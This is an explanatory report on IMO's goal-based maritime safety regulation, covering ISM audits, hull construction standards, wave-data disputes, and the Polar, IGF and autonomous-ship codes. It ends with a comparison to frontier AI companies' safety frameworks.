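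The sub-committee also discussed the Dali, a container ship that lost power while leaving Baltimore in March 2024 and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six road workers. The panel held its interviews only weeks later, and one company representative brought up the accident: "Broken ships crashing into bridges? That's not what we want to see." According to DNV, governments considered the accident's implications for the ISM guidelines and agreed to study them further between meetings. They have not yet agreed on any change in response.

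Clearer guidelines on what to check could help auditors judge whether a ship is at risk of losing power. Section 10 of the Code requires companies to identify critical equipment and take measures to make it reliable. In records from three classification societies, auditors based only 2.7% of their findings on ships on this requirement, compared with 22.1% on the one about routine inspections, repairs and maintenance records. Companies may be good at identifying critical equipment, but it is also much easier for an auditor to find an overdue job in a maintenance log than to judge whether a complicated electrical system will fail.

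The same July meeting reviewed 59 new accident investigations. Poor implementation of safety systems, weak risk assessment and deaths in enclosed spaces were again recurring problems. The sub-committee sent two other proposals, on fires aboard self-unloading bulk carriers and on inflatable lifejackets, to the Maritime Safety Committee's December 2026 session. The ISM guidelines will come later, and governments would have to decide separately whether to amend the Code.

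## Goal-based ship construction standards

The ISM Code regulates how companies run their ships. IMO's other departure from prescriptive rules concerns hull strength, which governments had mostly left to classification societies. In November 2002 the Bahamas and Greece proposed that IMO develop its own construction standards. Under the resulting system, IMO states what the hulls of large oil tankers and bulk carriers must achieve, classification societies write the detailed rules, and teams of experts check those rules against the requirements.

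### Tanker losses and competition over steel

In December 1999 the tanker Erika broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. A year later the Castor, loaded with petrol, cracked across its deck in the Mediterranean, and several countries refused to let it into port. In November 2002 a storm off Spain damaged the Prestige, which broke up six days later and spilled more than 60,000 tonnes of oil. All three ships were over 20 years old and had certificates from leading classification societies.

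The Bahamas was the flag state of the Prestige, and many owners of tankers and bulk carriers are based in Greece. The two governments took their proposal to IMO's Council in the same month that the Prestige sank. They had probably drafted it before the sinking, because governments normally submit papers weeks before a meeting. They wanted standards that would "permit innovation in design" but keep properly maintained ships safe "for their entire economic life", in the words of the preamble to the final standards, quoted in IACS's *Comments on document MSC 109/4/1* (2024).

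Part of the complaint was that classification societies had a commercial reason to require less steel. Each society had its own rules on the thickness of plates and the spacing of the stiffeners behind them, and it earned fees from ships built to those rules. A shipyard that sells a ship at a fixed price saves money by using less steel, so a society whose rules required less could win business from its competitors. As computers improved, engineers could calculate stresses more exactly and trim margins that older rules had included. The owner, who might have bought the ship second-hand, would pay for the extra repairs years later.

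The three tankers were weak evidence for new construction rules. They had been corroding for more than two decades, and poor maintenance or repairs may have mattered more than their original design. New standards would also apply only to future ships. The argument about competition was stronger. SOLAS had required ships to meet a recognized society's structural rules since 1998, but IMO did not check what those rules contained. IMO quoted its Secretary-General, Kitack Lim, as saying when the new system began in 2016 that the organization had previously had no direct oversight of those rules.

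### The five tiers

The standards have five tiers. IMO controls the first three.

| Tier | Content | Who writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Goals | IMO | A properly operated and maintained ship stays safe throughout its design life |
| II | Functional requirements | IMO | The design life is at least 25 years, in North Atlantic conditions |
| III | Verification | IMO writes the criteria, and expert teams carry out audits | Do the wave data properly represent the North Atlantic? |
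| IV | Detailed rules | Classification societies, or a flag state with its own rules | A formula for the thickness of a plate |
| V | Industry practices and standards | Shipyards, industry associations and standards bodies | How accurately welders must align two plates |

Tier II has 15 functional requirements, ranging from structural strength to recycling. Some contain a number, such as the 25-year design life, while others depend on judgement, such as the requirement for "adequate means of access" so that inspectors can reach all the internal structure.

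The Maritime Safety Committee began work on the standards in 2004 and approved the first two tiers in principle in May 2006. It adopted the whole system in May 2010 through three resolutions. MSC.287(87) contains the goals and functional requirements, IMO's *Resolution MSC.290(87)* (2010) makes them binding through SOLAS, and IMO's *Resolution MSC.296(87)* (2010) sets out how to verify that rules meet them. IMO's *Maritime Safety Committee (MSC), 87th session* (2010) calls the adoption a "historic change".

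The SOLAS amendment came into force in January 2012. It applies to oil tankers and bulk carriers at least 150 metres long with building contracts signed on or after 1 July 2016. Governments had originally planned to start in 2015. *Goal Based Standards (GBS)*, by the bulk carrier owners' association INTERCARGO, says they delayed the start to give IACS, the association of leading classification societies, time to combine its common rules for the two types of ship.

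### From a 25-year life to a steel plate

A naval architect cannot build "safe for 25 years" directly. The societies have to turn it into loads, and the loads into dimensions.

A ship that meets a wave every eight seconds meets roughly 100 million waves in 25 years. Engineers start from a scatter diagram, a table of how often each combination of wave height and period occurs. IACS publishes one for the North Atlantic in its Recommendation 34. Austefjord, de Hauteclocque and colleagues describe it in *Update of wave statistics standards for classification rules* as a basis for the design of almost all commercial ships. For each combination in the table, engineers calculate how hard the waves bend the hull and press on its plates, then weight the results by frequency.

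The latest version, IACS's *Standard Wave Data* (2022), recommends a return period of 25 years for extreme loads. Waves therefore exceed the design load once in 25 years on average, or about once in 100 million waves. If such events occur at random, the chance of at least one in 25 years is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%, so the design load is not a worst case. But the structural rules add safety factors, and most ships spend much of their lives in calmer seas than the North Atlantic.

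The next step is the plate. Consider a strip of hull plating between two stiffeners a distance s apart, with water pressing on it at pressure p. If the stiffeners hold its edges firmly, the strip collapses when the steel yields at both edges and in the middle. For a strip of unit width, this happens when

p × s² ÷ 8 = 2M

where M is the bending moment at which the steel yields through its whole thickness. For a plate of thickness t and strength σ, M = σ × t² ÷ 4. Substituting this and solving for t gives

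t = (s ÷ 2) × √(p ÷ σ)

Class rules use formulas of this kind, with a reduced value of σ because the plate also carries other stresses. For example, a plate might have stiffeners 800 mm apart and an allowed stress of 250 N/mm². At a depth of 17 metres, still water exerts a pressure of about 0.17 N/mm². If waves add 0.08 N/mm², the plate needs a thickness of 400 × √(0.25 ÷ 250), or about 12.6 mm. This is the net thickness, which must remain after corrosion. If the rules add 3 mm for corrosion, the yard might order a 16 mm plate.

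If new wave data reduced the wave pressure by 10%, the net thickness would fall by only about 0.2 mm. But a large ship has thousands of tonnes of plating, and waves also bend the hull as a whole, so even a small change in the scatter diagram can matter to a shipyard.

Fatigue needs a separate check, because repeated bending can crack a weld even if no single wave overloads it. A common approximation is that a weld survives N = K ÷ S³ cycles of stress S, where K depends on the type of weld. Engineers estimate how many cycles the weld will undergo at each stress level over the ship's design life, divide each estimate by N for that level, and add the results, which must total no more than 1.

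Ordinary waves cause most fatigue damage, so IACS bases the fatigue check on a load that one wave in 100 exceeds. Fatigue life is inversely proportional to the cube of the stress, so small errors in the calculated stress have large effects. If the real stresses are 20% higher than calculated, a weld designed to last 25 years lasts 25 ÷ 1.2³, or about 14.5 years.

### Fixed margins or a risk target

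This method is largely deterministic. Engineers choose a design load and show that the structure can carry it with a margin. The choice of load involves probability, but the standards do not set a maximum acceptable probability that the ship's structure will fail.

Some governments wanted IMO to set a maximum level of risk for ships. In May 2006 the Maritime Safety Committee endorsed parallel work on a "safety-level approach", according to MarineLink's *IMO Makes Progress on Goal Based Standards* (2006). A correspondence group was to estimate the level of safety that IMO's existing rules already implied, model the risks and consider how each type of failure contributed to the loss of a ship. IMO could then set the maximum, and designers would have to show that the whole ship stayed below it.

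A simplified example, in arbitrary units, shows what the two approaches measure. Suppose two ships, A and B, have the same average strength and the same average yearly maximum load, but engineers know much less about the loads on Ship B.

| | Ship A | Ship B |
|---|---|---|
| Average strength | 150 | 150 |
| Standard deviation of strength | 12 | 12 |
| Average highest load in a year | 100 | 100 |
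| Standard deviation of that load | 9 | 16 |
| Chance that load exceeds strength | 0.04% | 0.6% |

To find the last row, engineers divide the difference between strength and load by the combined uncertainty:

β = (150 − 100) ÷ √(12² + load deviation²)

This gives 3.33 for Ship A and 2.5 for Ship B, which a table of the normal distribution converts into probabilities of failure. Both ships would pass a rule requiring average strength to be 1.5 times the average load, although B is about 14 times as likely to fail. Only A would meet a target that limited the probability of failure to 0.1% a year.

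The same example shows the weakness of a risk target. Somebody has to choose the standard deviation of the load, and the right value depends heavily on the rarest waves, for which there are few data. A yard that wanted thinner steel could argue for 9 instead of 16. If its ship never broke, nobody would know whether the choice had been right. The level of risk is not explicit in a fixed rule, but two engineers who apply the rule to the same drawing should get roughly the same thickness. Since one aim of the standards was to stop societies from competing to use less steel, this was a considerable advantage.

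IMO already used risk estimates when it considered new rules. Its method, formal safety assessment, has five steps. Analysts identify hazards, estimate the risks, list measures that could reduce them, compare costs and benefits, and recommend a decision. One common measure is

net cost per death averted = (cost of the measure − money it saves) ÷ expected deaths averted

If a change costs $250,000 per ship, saves $50,000 in repairs and prevents an expected 0.1 deaths over the ship's life, its net cost is $2 million per death averted. IMO studies have often used $3 million as the limit, so this change would pass.

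Formal safety assessments can disagree. In December 2002 the Maritime Safety Committee decided to require double sides on large new bulk carriers, a decision supported by such assessments. In 2004, after Greece submitted a study that reached a different conclusion, the committee made double sides optional. Supporters of risk methods can reply that the studies at least showed which assumptions were in dispute, which a rule about plate thickness would not do.

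IMO later issued interim guidelines on the safety-level approach, but the standards for tankers and bulk carriers still contain fixed requirements and no numerical risk target.

### How experts audit the rules

A classification society that wants IMO's approval submits its complete structural rules and the research behind them. It also assesses its rules against every criterion, explains how it justified its safety factors, and applies the rules to a representative ship. A flag state that recognizes the society must support the application.

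IMO's Secretary-General then appoints a team of three or five experts. Under the 2010 guidelines, governments and non-governmental organizations with official status at IMO can nominate them. The experts act independently and must have no conflict of interest, but they need to know classification rules well, so many suitable people have probably worked for a classification society at some point.

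The team checks a sample of the material and sends its preliminary findings to the society. It can report a non-conformity only if a majority of its members agree. Individual votes are confidential, but the final report must include the minority's view. Milder findings are called observations, as in ISM audits. The society can appeal, and the Maritime Safety Committee makes the final decision.

These audits have milder consequences than audits under the ISM Code, where a major non-conformity can keep a ship in port. If an audit team finds that structural rules do not conform, the classification society must revise them and submit a new self-assessment, but ships contracted under the revised rules may count as compliant in the meantime. This avoids stopping shipyards in the middle of an order, but it removes much of the pressure on the society to finish the corrections quickly.

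### What the first round found

The first applications were due by the end of 2013, according to MarineLink's *Goal-Based Standards Verification Process Underway* (2014). Twelve societies applied, all members of IACS. Most of their rules for these ships came from the shared Common Structural Rules, so much of the evidence was the same for all 12. Five teams examined it between March 2014 and July 2015.

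IACS (2020) reproduced many of the auditors' observations, along with its responses up to February of that year. They include the following:

| Subject | What the auditors found | IACS's response by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Wave data | No revision since 2001, and too little proof that the data represented the North Atlantic | A team was revising the data |
| Wave loads | No comparison with experiments or ships in service | Work postponed until the wave data were ready |
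| Fatigue | A comparison with only five samples from ships in service, with inconclusive results | A new technical report |
| Corrosion | An assumption about lost steel that made fatigue results too optimistic | A new technical report |
| Unusual designs | No common procedure for giving them "special consideration" | Guidelines approved in 2018 |
| Software | No formal procedure for comparing the societies' programs | A procedure approved in 2018 |
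| Structural continuity | Requirements too general to verify | A paper listing the relevant rules |

The corrosion finding shows how closely the auditors read the rules. The rules' fatigue calculations used half the full corrosion allowance as a ship's average loss of steel over its life, which is correct if steel corrodes at a steady rate. The auditors pointed to statistical models in which more of the loss comes early, so the average is higher. For a 15 mm plate with a 3 mm allowance, the rules would use an average thickness of 13.5 mm. If the true average were 13 mm, stresses under direct tension would be about 4% higher and the plate's fatigue life about 11% shorter.

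The auditors found that the rules gave credit for weld treatments that improve fatigue resistance, provided an effective coating protected the weld. But SOLAS coating standards aim to keep coatings in good condition for only 15 years, and another part of the same rules said designers should get no credit for coatings. IACS planned to change this rule.

The auditors criticised the common rules for containing only "high level goal-based statements" on structural continuity, unlike the older rules of the major classification societies. Continuity concerns how the main structural members taper off at the ends of the cargo area, where an abrupt change would concentrate stress. The criticism is surprising in a system designed to encourage goals, but someone eventually has to specify the detail, and under the five tiers this is the societies' job.

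The most important finding was probably that IACS had not compared its rules with ships in service. IACS replied that the rules already reflected successful operation, because societies had adjusted them over the years in response to experience. That is a reasonable account of how class rules developed, but the auditors had asked for evidence, and at a meeting in May 2015 IACS could not show that it had a procedure for collecting the data systematically.

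In December 2015, IACS submitted plans to address the findings, according to Maritime Cyprus, a shipping news site. In May 2016, the Maritime Safety Committee confirmed that the rules of all 12 societies conformed to the standards. InterManager's *IMO Maritime Safety Committee (MSC), 96th Session* (2016) reports that the committee considered the audits together and made one decision for all of them. The new requirements were due to apply six weeks later, so a refusal would have left yards and owners uncertain about the rules for nearly every large tanker and bulk carrier.

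The societies could gain approval without resolving every observation. In March 2020 IACS was still reporting on at least 20 from the first round. It planned changes to the common rules in response to two of them and answered most of the others with studies, guidelines or fuller explanations. That may often have been the right response, since the auditors had usually asked for justification rather than thicker steel. The number of observations is therefore a poor measure of how much the audits changed ships.

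### The dispute over wave data

The auditors' criticism of the wave data led to a substantial revision, though perhaps not the one they expected. They had noted that modern data showed higher average waves in the North Atlantic and more extreme weather in recent years. In January 2023, IACS published a new scatter diagram that combined reconstructions of past weather with the tracked positions of ships, so it described the waves that ships had actually met. Because ships try to avoid storms, such a diagram contains fewer very high waves than one that covers the whole ocean equally.

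Three shipowners' associations (ICS, INTERTANKO and INTERCARGO) and the Royal Institution of Naval Architects (RINA) raised several concerns about the new data in *Comments on the review of the North Atlantic wave data* (2023). According to IACS, they wanted the rules to reflect "the most extreme conditions experienced by ships". Cyprus, Greece and Malta supported a further paper by the same four organizations, *Current status of IACS Rec.34/Rev.2* (2024).

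In September 2023, at the request of its members, IACS asked IMO for a special audit of the revision. The audit team said in its final report that the effects of avoiding bad weather became more significant with the new data, and that the structural rules and safety margins should account for this.

IACS replied to the owners that SOLAS already requires masters to plan routes around bad weather. It argued that if designers ignored this, owners might put commercial interests ahead of caution, especially as AI-based software encouraged more aggressive routing. It also said that design loads should be based on probabilities over a ship's life, not on the worst conditions recorded.

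IACS is right that a standard needs some probability, because a wave worse than the worst on record is always possible. But this does not fully answer the owners, because the probability of meeting a high wave also depends on how masters behave. A master with a poor forecast, or under company pressure to arrive early, may sail into waves that the table treats as very rare. A designer who assumes good seamanship is therefore relying on the company to support it.

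IACS asked the Maritime Safety Committee to encourage structural rules that reflect the safety benefits of other measures, such as the ISM Code. If classification societies reduced a margin in the hull rules for this reason, part of the hull's strength would depend on safety management, whose effect on accidents researchers have struggled to measure.

IACS agreed in 2024 to revise the wave data again and accept a further audit. In a presentation to INTERCARGO, IACS (2025) described the old wave data as inaccurate or obsolete but the loads in the current rules as safe. Both statements can be true, because classification societies have adjusted their rules to match ships that survived. If so, the main evidence for safety is the ships' record, which the auditors had asked IACS to document, rather than the calculation from wave data.

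The shipping news site NAFSGreen reports that IACS decided to keep revising the common rules and to consult the industry more widely through 2026. The decision came more than a decade after the auditors criticised the data.

### Later audits

IMO also audits changes to approved rules. The first audit, in 2018, found two non-conformities and four observations common to the societies, according to IACS's *Corrective/improvement action plans submitted in response to the findings*. Under the 2010 guidelines, IMO aimed to audit 10% of rule changes each year. IMO revised the guidelines in 2018, and each audit now covers three years of changes.

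The fourth of these audits covered changes from 2022 to 2024. In May 2026 the Maritime Safety Committee approved the audit report and confirmed that the common rules and the rules of 14 organizations still complied. The auditors had found one non-conformity, at Biro Klasifikasi Indonesia (BKI), Indonesia's classification society, and the committee asked BKI for a plan to correct it.

BKI had joined the system later than the original 12, and its first audit had found ten non-conformities. At the same meeting, the committee confirmed that BKI had corrected them, subject to conditions and two new observations. One government disagreed about a finding on wave data. It thought BKI might still be using the 2023 version without having documented the effect on its ships, and wanted the finding to stay open until BKI had fully returned to the previous version, which auditors had criticised in 2015.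 The committee asked the audit team to clarify its conclusion, according to IMO's report of the meeting.

Ten years after the first approvals, some delegations also asked whether the audit teams' recommendations were binding. The committee agreed to set up a working group on the audit process at its December 2026 session.

### Rules on paper and ships at sea

The auditors check that a classification society's rules exist and make sense, including the rules on construction quality and surveys that the standards require. They do not check that anyone in the yard follows them. A society can still apply excellent rules badly, and a surveyor can still miss a poorly welded plate.

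The 2025 audit team raised both this problem and concerns about the software that societies use to apply the common rules. The calculations are so complex that a software error could produce a plate that is too thin, even if the formula in the rules is correct. IACS's *Comments on document MSC 111/4/2* (2026) replied that both subjects lay outside the audits. On implementation, it pointed out that flag states must already supervise the societies that work for them, and that IMO audits the flag states.

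This accurately describes who is responsible, but IMO's 2024 study of the ISM Code found such supervision uneven. If supervision of structural work is also uneven, approved rules provide less assurance than they appear to.

There seems to be no published evidence on whether the scheme has reduced structural failures, and it is too early to expect much. Yards delivered most of the first ships built to the standards only in the late 2010s or later, while the Erika and the Prestige were 24 and 26 years old when they broke up. Hull failures are also rare. Suppose 3,000 ships had each sailed for five years under the new standards, and that one ship in 10,000 would normally break up each year. The expected number of losses would be 1.5, or 0.75 if the standards halved the risk, so a record of no losses would be unsurprising in either case.

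Cracks and worn plates would provide earlier evidence. Classification societies already survey ships regularly, so they could compare repairs at five, ten and fifteen years with what the rules predict. This resembles the benchmarking that the first auditors requested. IACS (2026) reported in March that a project team was still working on the comparison for wave loads, nearly 11 years after the auditors' finding.

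The effect of IMO's audits would be hard to separate from that of the common rules, even with good data. IACS introduced its first Common Structural Rules in April 2006, four years before governments adopted the standards and ten years before they applied. IMO planned to use these rules in its trial of the verification process. The combined version for tankers and bulk carriers took effect in July 2015, so ships contracted over the next year could follow essentially the same rules as those contracted after July 2016.

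The common rules therefore limited competition to allow less steel before IMO had carried out any audits. A classification society could no longer attract yards by allowing thinner plates if its main competitors used the same formulas. But the societies wrote these rules while governments were debating whether to take more control, and may have agreed on them partly for that reason.

BKI's audit is better evidence that the audits were useful. The common rules could not ensure that a classification society outside the original group had sound rules of its own, and IMO's first audit of BKI found ten places where its rules did not meet the standards.

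## Goal-based codes for polar waters, new fuels and autonomous ships

The goals for tanker hulls rest on detailed rules that classification societies had refined over many decades. IMO has since applied goals to much less familiar hazards, such as sailing far from rescue in polar waters, burning gas in ships' engines and leaving the bridge unattended. IMO traces the goal-based approach to the 1990s, when the Maritime Safety Committee recognized that prescriptive rules could not accommodate new ship designs.

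These newer codes apply directly to ships. A flag state or its recognized organization decides whether each ship complies, instead of IMO auditing a classification society's rules.

### Permission to depart from a rule

SOLAS already let designers depart from some prescriptive rules. From July 2002 they could propose a different fire safety arrangement if an engineering analysis supported it, as IMO's *Guidelines on alternative design and arrangements for fire safety* (2001) describe. Governments extended this option to machinery and life-saving equipment in January 2009, according to IMO's *Revised Guidelines on Alternative Design and Arrangements for SOLAS Chapters II-1 and III* (2019). The designer must show that the alternative is at least as safe as the prescribed arrangement.

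Suppose a cruise line wants lifeboats that hold 300 people, although IMO's life-saving code limits each boat to 150. The designer identifies the purpose of the limit, then compares the large boats with ordinary ones on how long boarding takes, whether the crew can launch the boat when the ship leans, and what happens if a boat fails.

If a ship carries half as many lifeboats, each holding twice as many people, the expected number of stranded people stays the same as long as every boat is equally likely to fail. But each failure strands twice as many people. The designer might add a backup launching system or spare liferafts, and the flag state must decide whether this is enough. Its decision may depend on whether it compares the average outcome or the worst one.

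### Lifeboats in ice and gas tanks in collisions

The Polar Code and the IGF Code, which covers ships that use gas or other fuels that ignite at low temperatures, both took effect on 1 January 2017. Their chapters start with a goal, followed by the functional requirements needed to achieve it and then detailed regulations. A ship meets a functional requirement if it complies with the associated regulations, or if the flag state approves an alternative design for some parts and the rest comply. IMO (2014) explained that its ship design sub-committee chose this form for the Polar Code to leave enough flexibility for alternative designs.

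The table shows part of one chapter from each code.

| Layer | Polar Code: life-saving equipment | IGF Code: ship design |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Safe escape, evacuation and survival | Safe location and protection of fuel tanks and related equipment |
| One functional requirement | Resources to keep people alive after they abandon ship, on water, ice or land, until rescue | Fuel tanks placed to minimize the chance of damage in a collision or grounding |
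| Prescribed means | Partially or totally enclosed lifeboats, with searchlights for voyages in long periods of darkness | Tanks at least one-fifth of the ship's breadth from its side, or 11.5 m if that is less |
| Alternative | A design that analysis shows to be equivalent | Same |

The Polar Code requires companies to plan for at least five days before rescue. This minimum is prescriptive, but the company has to work out much of what people would need to survive that long in the conditions it expects. Other chapters leave less choice. For example, designers checking the stability of a ship that is likely to ice up must assume 30 kg of ice on each square metre of exposed deck. A ship with 2,000 m² of such deck must therefore stay stable with 60 tonnes of ice on the deck, as well as ice on its sides.

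The IGF chapter is more detailed still. A ship 32 m wide must normally keep its fuel tanks 6.4 m from its side. If the designer wants to put a tank closer, the chapter offers a calculation instead:

f = (chance that damage occurs along the tank's length) × (chance that it reaches as far in as the tank) × (chance that it reaches as high as the tank's underside)

The result must be below 0.02 for a passenger ship and 0.04 for a cargo ship. Suppose the first two values are 0.08 and 0.5, and the underside of the tank is 3.9 m above the waterline. The IGF Code's formula for height gives 1 − 0.8 × (3.9 ÷ 7.8), or 0.6. The product is 0.024, which is acceptable for a cargo ship but not a passenger ship. This product is lower than the real chance of damage in a collision because it leaves out longer gashes that begin or end beyond the tank.

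A designer who cannot meet either test can still propose an alternative design, but the flag state must not accept an operating procedure in place of equipment that the IGF Code prescribes. For example, a company could not replace a required gas detector with hourly leak checks by the crew. This is stricter than the approach IACS argued for, in which hull rules would reflect the safety benefits of good management.

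For natural gas, much of the IGF Code consists of prescriptive rules under goal-based headings. The Indian classification society IRClass noted that when governments adopted the code, its detailed requirements covered only gas fuels. Designers of ships that burned methanol or another new fuel had goals to meet but no equivalent detailed requirements, so they had to rely on alternative design. IMO has been filling these gaps with interim guidelines. In May 2026 it approved guidelines for hydrogen as fuel and for gas carriers that burn their ammonia cargo, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026).

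### The code for autonomous ships

At the same meeting, governments adopted IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). It took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. It covers only cargo ships, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) gives the minimum size as 500 gross tonnage. The code can apply to a single function, such as collision avoidance, while a crew on board does everything else. SOLAS still applies, and the code supplements it where the flag state finds existing rules impracticable or insufficient.

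Approval has five steps: preliminary design, preliminary approval, testing, final approval and operation. The applicant first describes how the ship will operate, including its "operational envelope", the conditions in which it can sail safely. A risk assessment must then cover hazards such as software failure, cyberattacks and several systems failing together. The flag state must be satisfied that the ship is as safe as a conventional one.

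According to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026), a project announced in June 2026 by ABS, a shipowner, a shipyard and a navigation company is studying a large ore carrier whose bridge would be unattended only in low-risk conditions such as open ocean. These conditions, called the operational envelope, might include a maximum wave height and a minimum distance from other ships. If the radar failed and the ship could no longer stay within the envelope, it would have to enter a planned "fallback state", perhaps by slowing down and calling an officer to the bridge. If the owner later changed how the ship operated, the owner would have to repeat the affected part of the risk assessment.

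Every ship must have a human master who can intervene. The master can work from a remote operations centre ashore, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, though only one can be responsible at a time. The navigation system needs an immediate override that is simple to use and independent of the system it controls.

A remote operator also needs time to understand the situation before taking over. The MASS Code requires "ample time" without giving a figure. At 20 knots a ship travels one nautical mile in three minutes. If the operator needs that long, the software has to detect a problem at least a mile before the last point at which a person could solve it. Against an oncoming ship at the same speed, the gap closes by two miles in that time.

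The remote centre needs a certificate for each ship it operates, issued by that ship's flag state or an organization acting for it, so a centre that controls ships under three flags must satisfy three governments. The shipping company must extend its ISM safety management system to the centre. If another firm runs the centre, that firm can instead have its own safety management system and certificates, modelled on those of the ISM Code.

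IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) describes Parts I and II of the MASS Code as prescriptive and Part III as goal-based. But many provisions in Parts I and II are broad principles, such as that software should be transparent and robust. One of the few numerical provisions is that operating data be kept for at least 30 days. Part III has "expected performances" where the Polar Code has regulations, though not in every chapter. The chapter on connectivity requires a link to shore that is adequate for safe operation but sets no maximum delay.

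This makes equivalence harder to judge than in the other two codes. A designer who moves a gas tank can compare the new position with the prescribed one, but the designer of an autonomous ship has to match the safety "expected of a conventional ship", which nobody has quantified.

### Why governments started with a trial

Few ships yet operate without a crew or under remote control. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* (2026) explains that a voluntary code lets governments test its provisions before making them binding. The ISM Code also grew out of voluntary guidelines, but governments made those compulsory in response to a fatal fire, without a planned trial.

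The plan for training is an example of how the trial is supposed to work. Governments agreed to put general provisions in the voluntary code, write guidance during an "experience-building phase", and set mandatory standards later. Some delegations already thought the text went too far. One said there was too little experience to decide whether a remote centre could count as part of a ship's bridge under the watchkeeping rules. The working group kept the provision, which lets each flag state decide.

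The trial will collect operational data, and IMO also has to decide what format the data should take and who may see it. Delegations wanted evidence on what masters and remote operators need to know, how people and automated systems work together, and whether communication networks have enough capacity. Japan proposed a standard feedback form. One Sea, an industry association, wanted the trial to record barriers to new technology as well.

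In May the working group ran out of time to draft a framework for the trial. IMO left the reporting template and the design of a data repository to the committee's December 2026 session, five months after the MASS Code took effect. An owner who keeps data for only the minimum 30 days could delete the first months' records before governments agree on which data they want. Shipping Australia's *IMO's autonomous ship code experience building phase EBP where real work begins* argues that the trial should be a "stress test" of the code rather than a passive reporting exercise.

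Accident counts alone will not be much of a test. Suppose 50 ships take part for three years and none has a serious accident. Statisticians estimate the highest accident rate that is still consistent with such a record, at 95% confidence, by dividing 3 by the number of ship-years:

3 ÷ (50 × 3) = 2% a year

If conventional ships had serious accidents at a rate of 1% a year, this perfect record could not show that autonomous ships were as safe. Showing that would take twice as many ship-years without an accident. Lost connections, entries into a fallback state and times a person had to override the software would be more informative because they happen more often. The MASS Code requires systems to record enough to reconstruct what the ship and its software did, so owners should have this information if they keep the records.

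The ships will not be typical either. If most owners begin as cautiously as the ore carrier project, the trial will produce a lot of data from the open ocean and little from crowded harbours, where the software's task would be hardest.

The schedule has already slipped. *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* (Cain and Orford, 2022) reported that IMO planned to adopt the voluntary code in late 2024 and have a mandatory one in force by January 2028. IMO now plans to adopt the mandatory code by July 2030, for entry into force in January 2032 at the earliest. Several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036. According to DNV, governments do not have to finish the trial before they adopt the mandatory code. This prevents a slow trial from delaying the rules indefinitely, but governments could adopt binding rules before they have the evidence.

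### Who can judge equivalence?

Flag states may reach different decisions about the same design, and an owner can register a ship with whichever is easiest to persuade. Governments discussed a similar problem in May 2026 when they considered gas carriers that burn fuels not covered by the gas carrier code. One view was that the effectiveness of voluntary guidelines would depend on how rigorously each flag state applied them. Supporters considered guidelines a practical way to keep up with new fuels. Some suggested that the guidelines should include a minimum set of safety objectives, and that IMO could make the most important provisions mandatory after more experience.

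SOLAS also requires flag states to send IMO information about the alternative designs they approve, so other governments can examine them. This makes lenient approvals easier to spot, but usually only after the flag state has granted them. A port inspector with a few hours on board is unlikely to repeat the engineering analysis.

Coastal states also want a say over autonomous ships. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* notes that the draft resolution's appeal to let these ships into coastal waters raised a question of consistency with the law of the sea. One government reiterated its right to regulate their entry. The final resolution urges governments to facilitate the ships' operation only if satisfied that the ships comply, and allows for additional safety measures within their own jurisdictions.

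Many flag states also lack the expertise to assess such designs, a concern delegations raised for developing countries in particular. IMO's guidelines on alternatives expect the applicant and the flag state to work "in cooperation", which gives officials access to the designer's knowledge but makes them depend on it. Flag states can delegate the assessment to a classification society, but societies also help to develop the technology. ABS, for example, is a partner in the ore carrier study and is also evaluating the concept's safety. Its engineers may be the best people to find the flaws, but a flag state that relied on them would still need someone who could question their conclusions.

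Designers complain instead about uncertainty. A shipyard that follows a prescriptive rule knows in advance that its ship will pass, while one that proposes an alternative may have to redesign the ship if the flag state is not convinced. Before governments adopted the MASS Code, IACS called for clearer expectations about how autonomy should fit into existing rules, according to Riviera's *Autonomy must be fit for purpose as MASS Code is finalised*.

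The Polar and IGF codes largely meet this complaint by keeping a prescribed route for designers who do not want to innovate. The MASS Code offers preliminary approval, which can reveal a disagreement before the yard has spent much on construction, but the ship still has to pass its tests. More detailed requirements would give designers greater certainty, but other delegations warned against creating barriers while the technology is still changing. For example, designers would know what to build if the code set a maximum delay for the link to shore, but governments do not yet have the operating data to choose one.

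## Frontier AI safety frameworks compared with ship safety management

Governments that want to regulate the most capable AI models lack operating data, as IMO did when it wrote the MASS Code. Several have asked developers to write their own safety plans instead of imposing detailed technical rules. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, describes nearly all Western AI regulation so far as management-based, because it requires or encourages firms to evaluate their own risks and plan how to manage them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such regulation covers.

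### What the frameworks contain

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of the most capable models sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks. Twelve companies published such frameworks after a 2024 international summit in Seoul. Anthropic calls its document a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the frameworks focus mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks, and on models that act autonomously.

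Most frameworks use some form of if-then rule. The developer chooses a capability that would make a model dangerous, tests for it, and promises certain safeguards if the model has it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, has two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind uses a similar system of "critical capability levels".

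*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complete version of this method. The company decides how much risk it will accept. It then pairs each measure of danger with a standard that its safeguards must meet, and shows why meeting the standard keeps the risk within that limit. If it cannot meet the standard, it pauses development or release.

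A simplified example shows how the parts connect:

expected disasters per year = serious attempts × chance that the model's help is decisive × share of attempts that get past the safeguards

Suppose ten groups a year seek help with a biological weapon from a company's AI model, and the help would be decisive in 1% of cases. Without safeguards, the company would expect 0.1 disasters a year. If it accepts no more than 0.001 a year, its safeguards can let through at most 1% of attempts (0.001 ÷ 0.1). If tests show that 3% get through, the company has to improve the safeguards or hold back the model.

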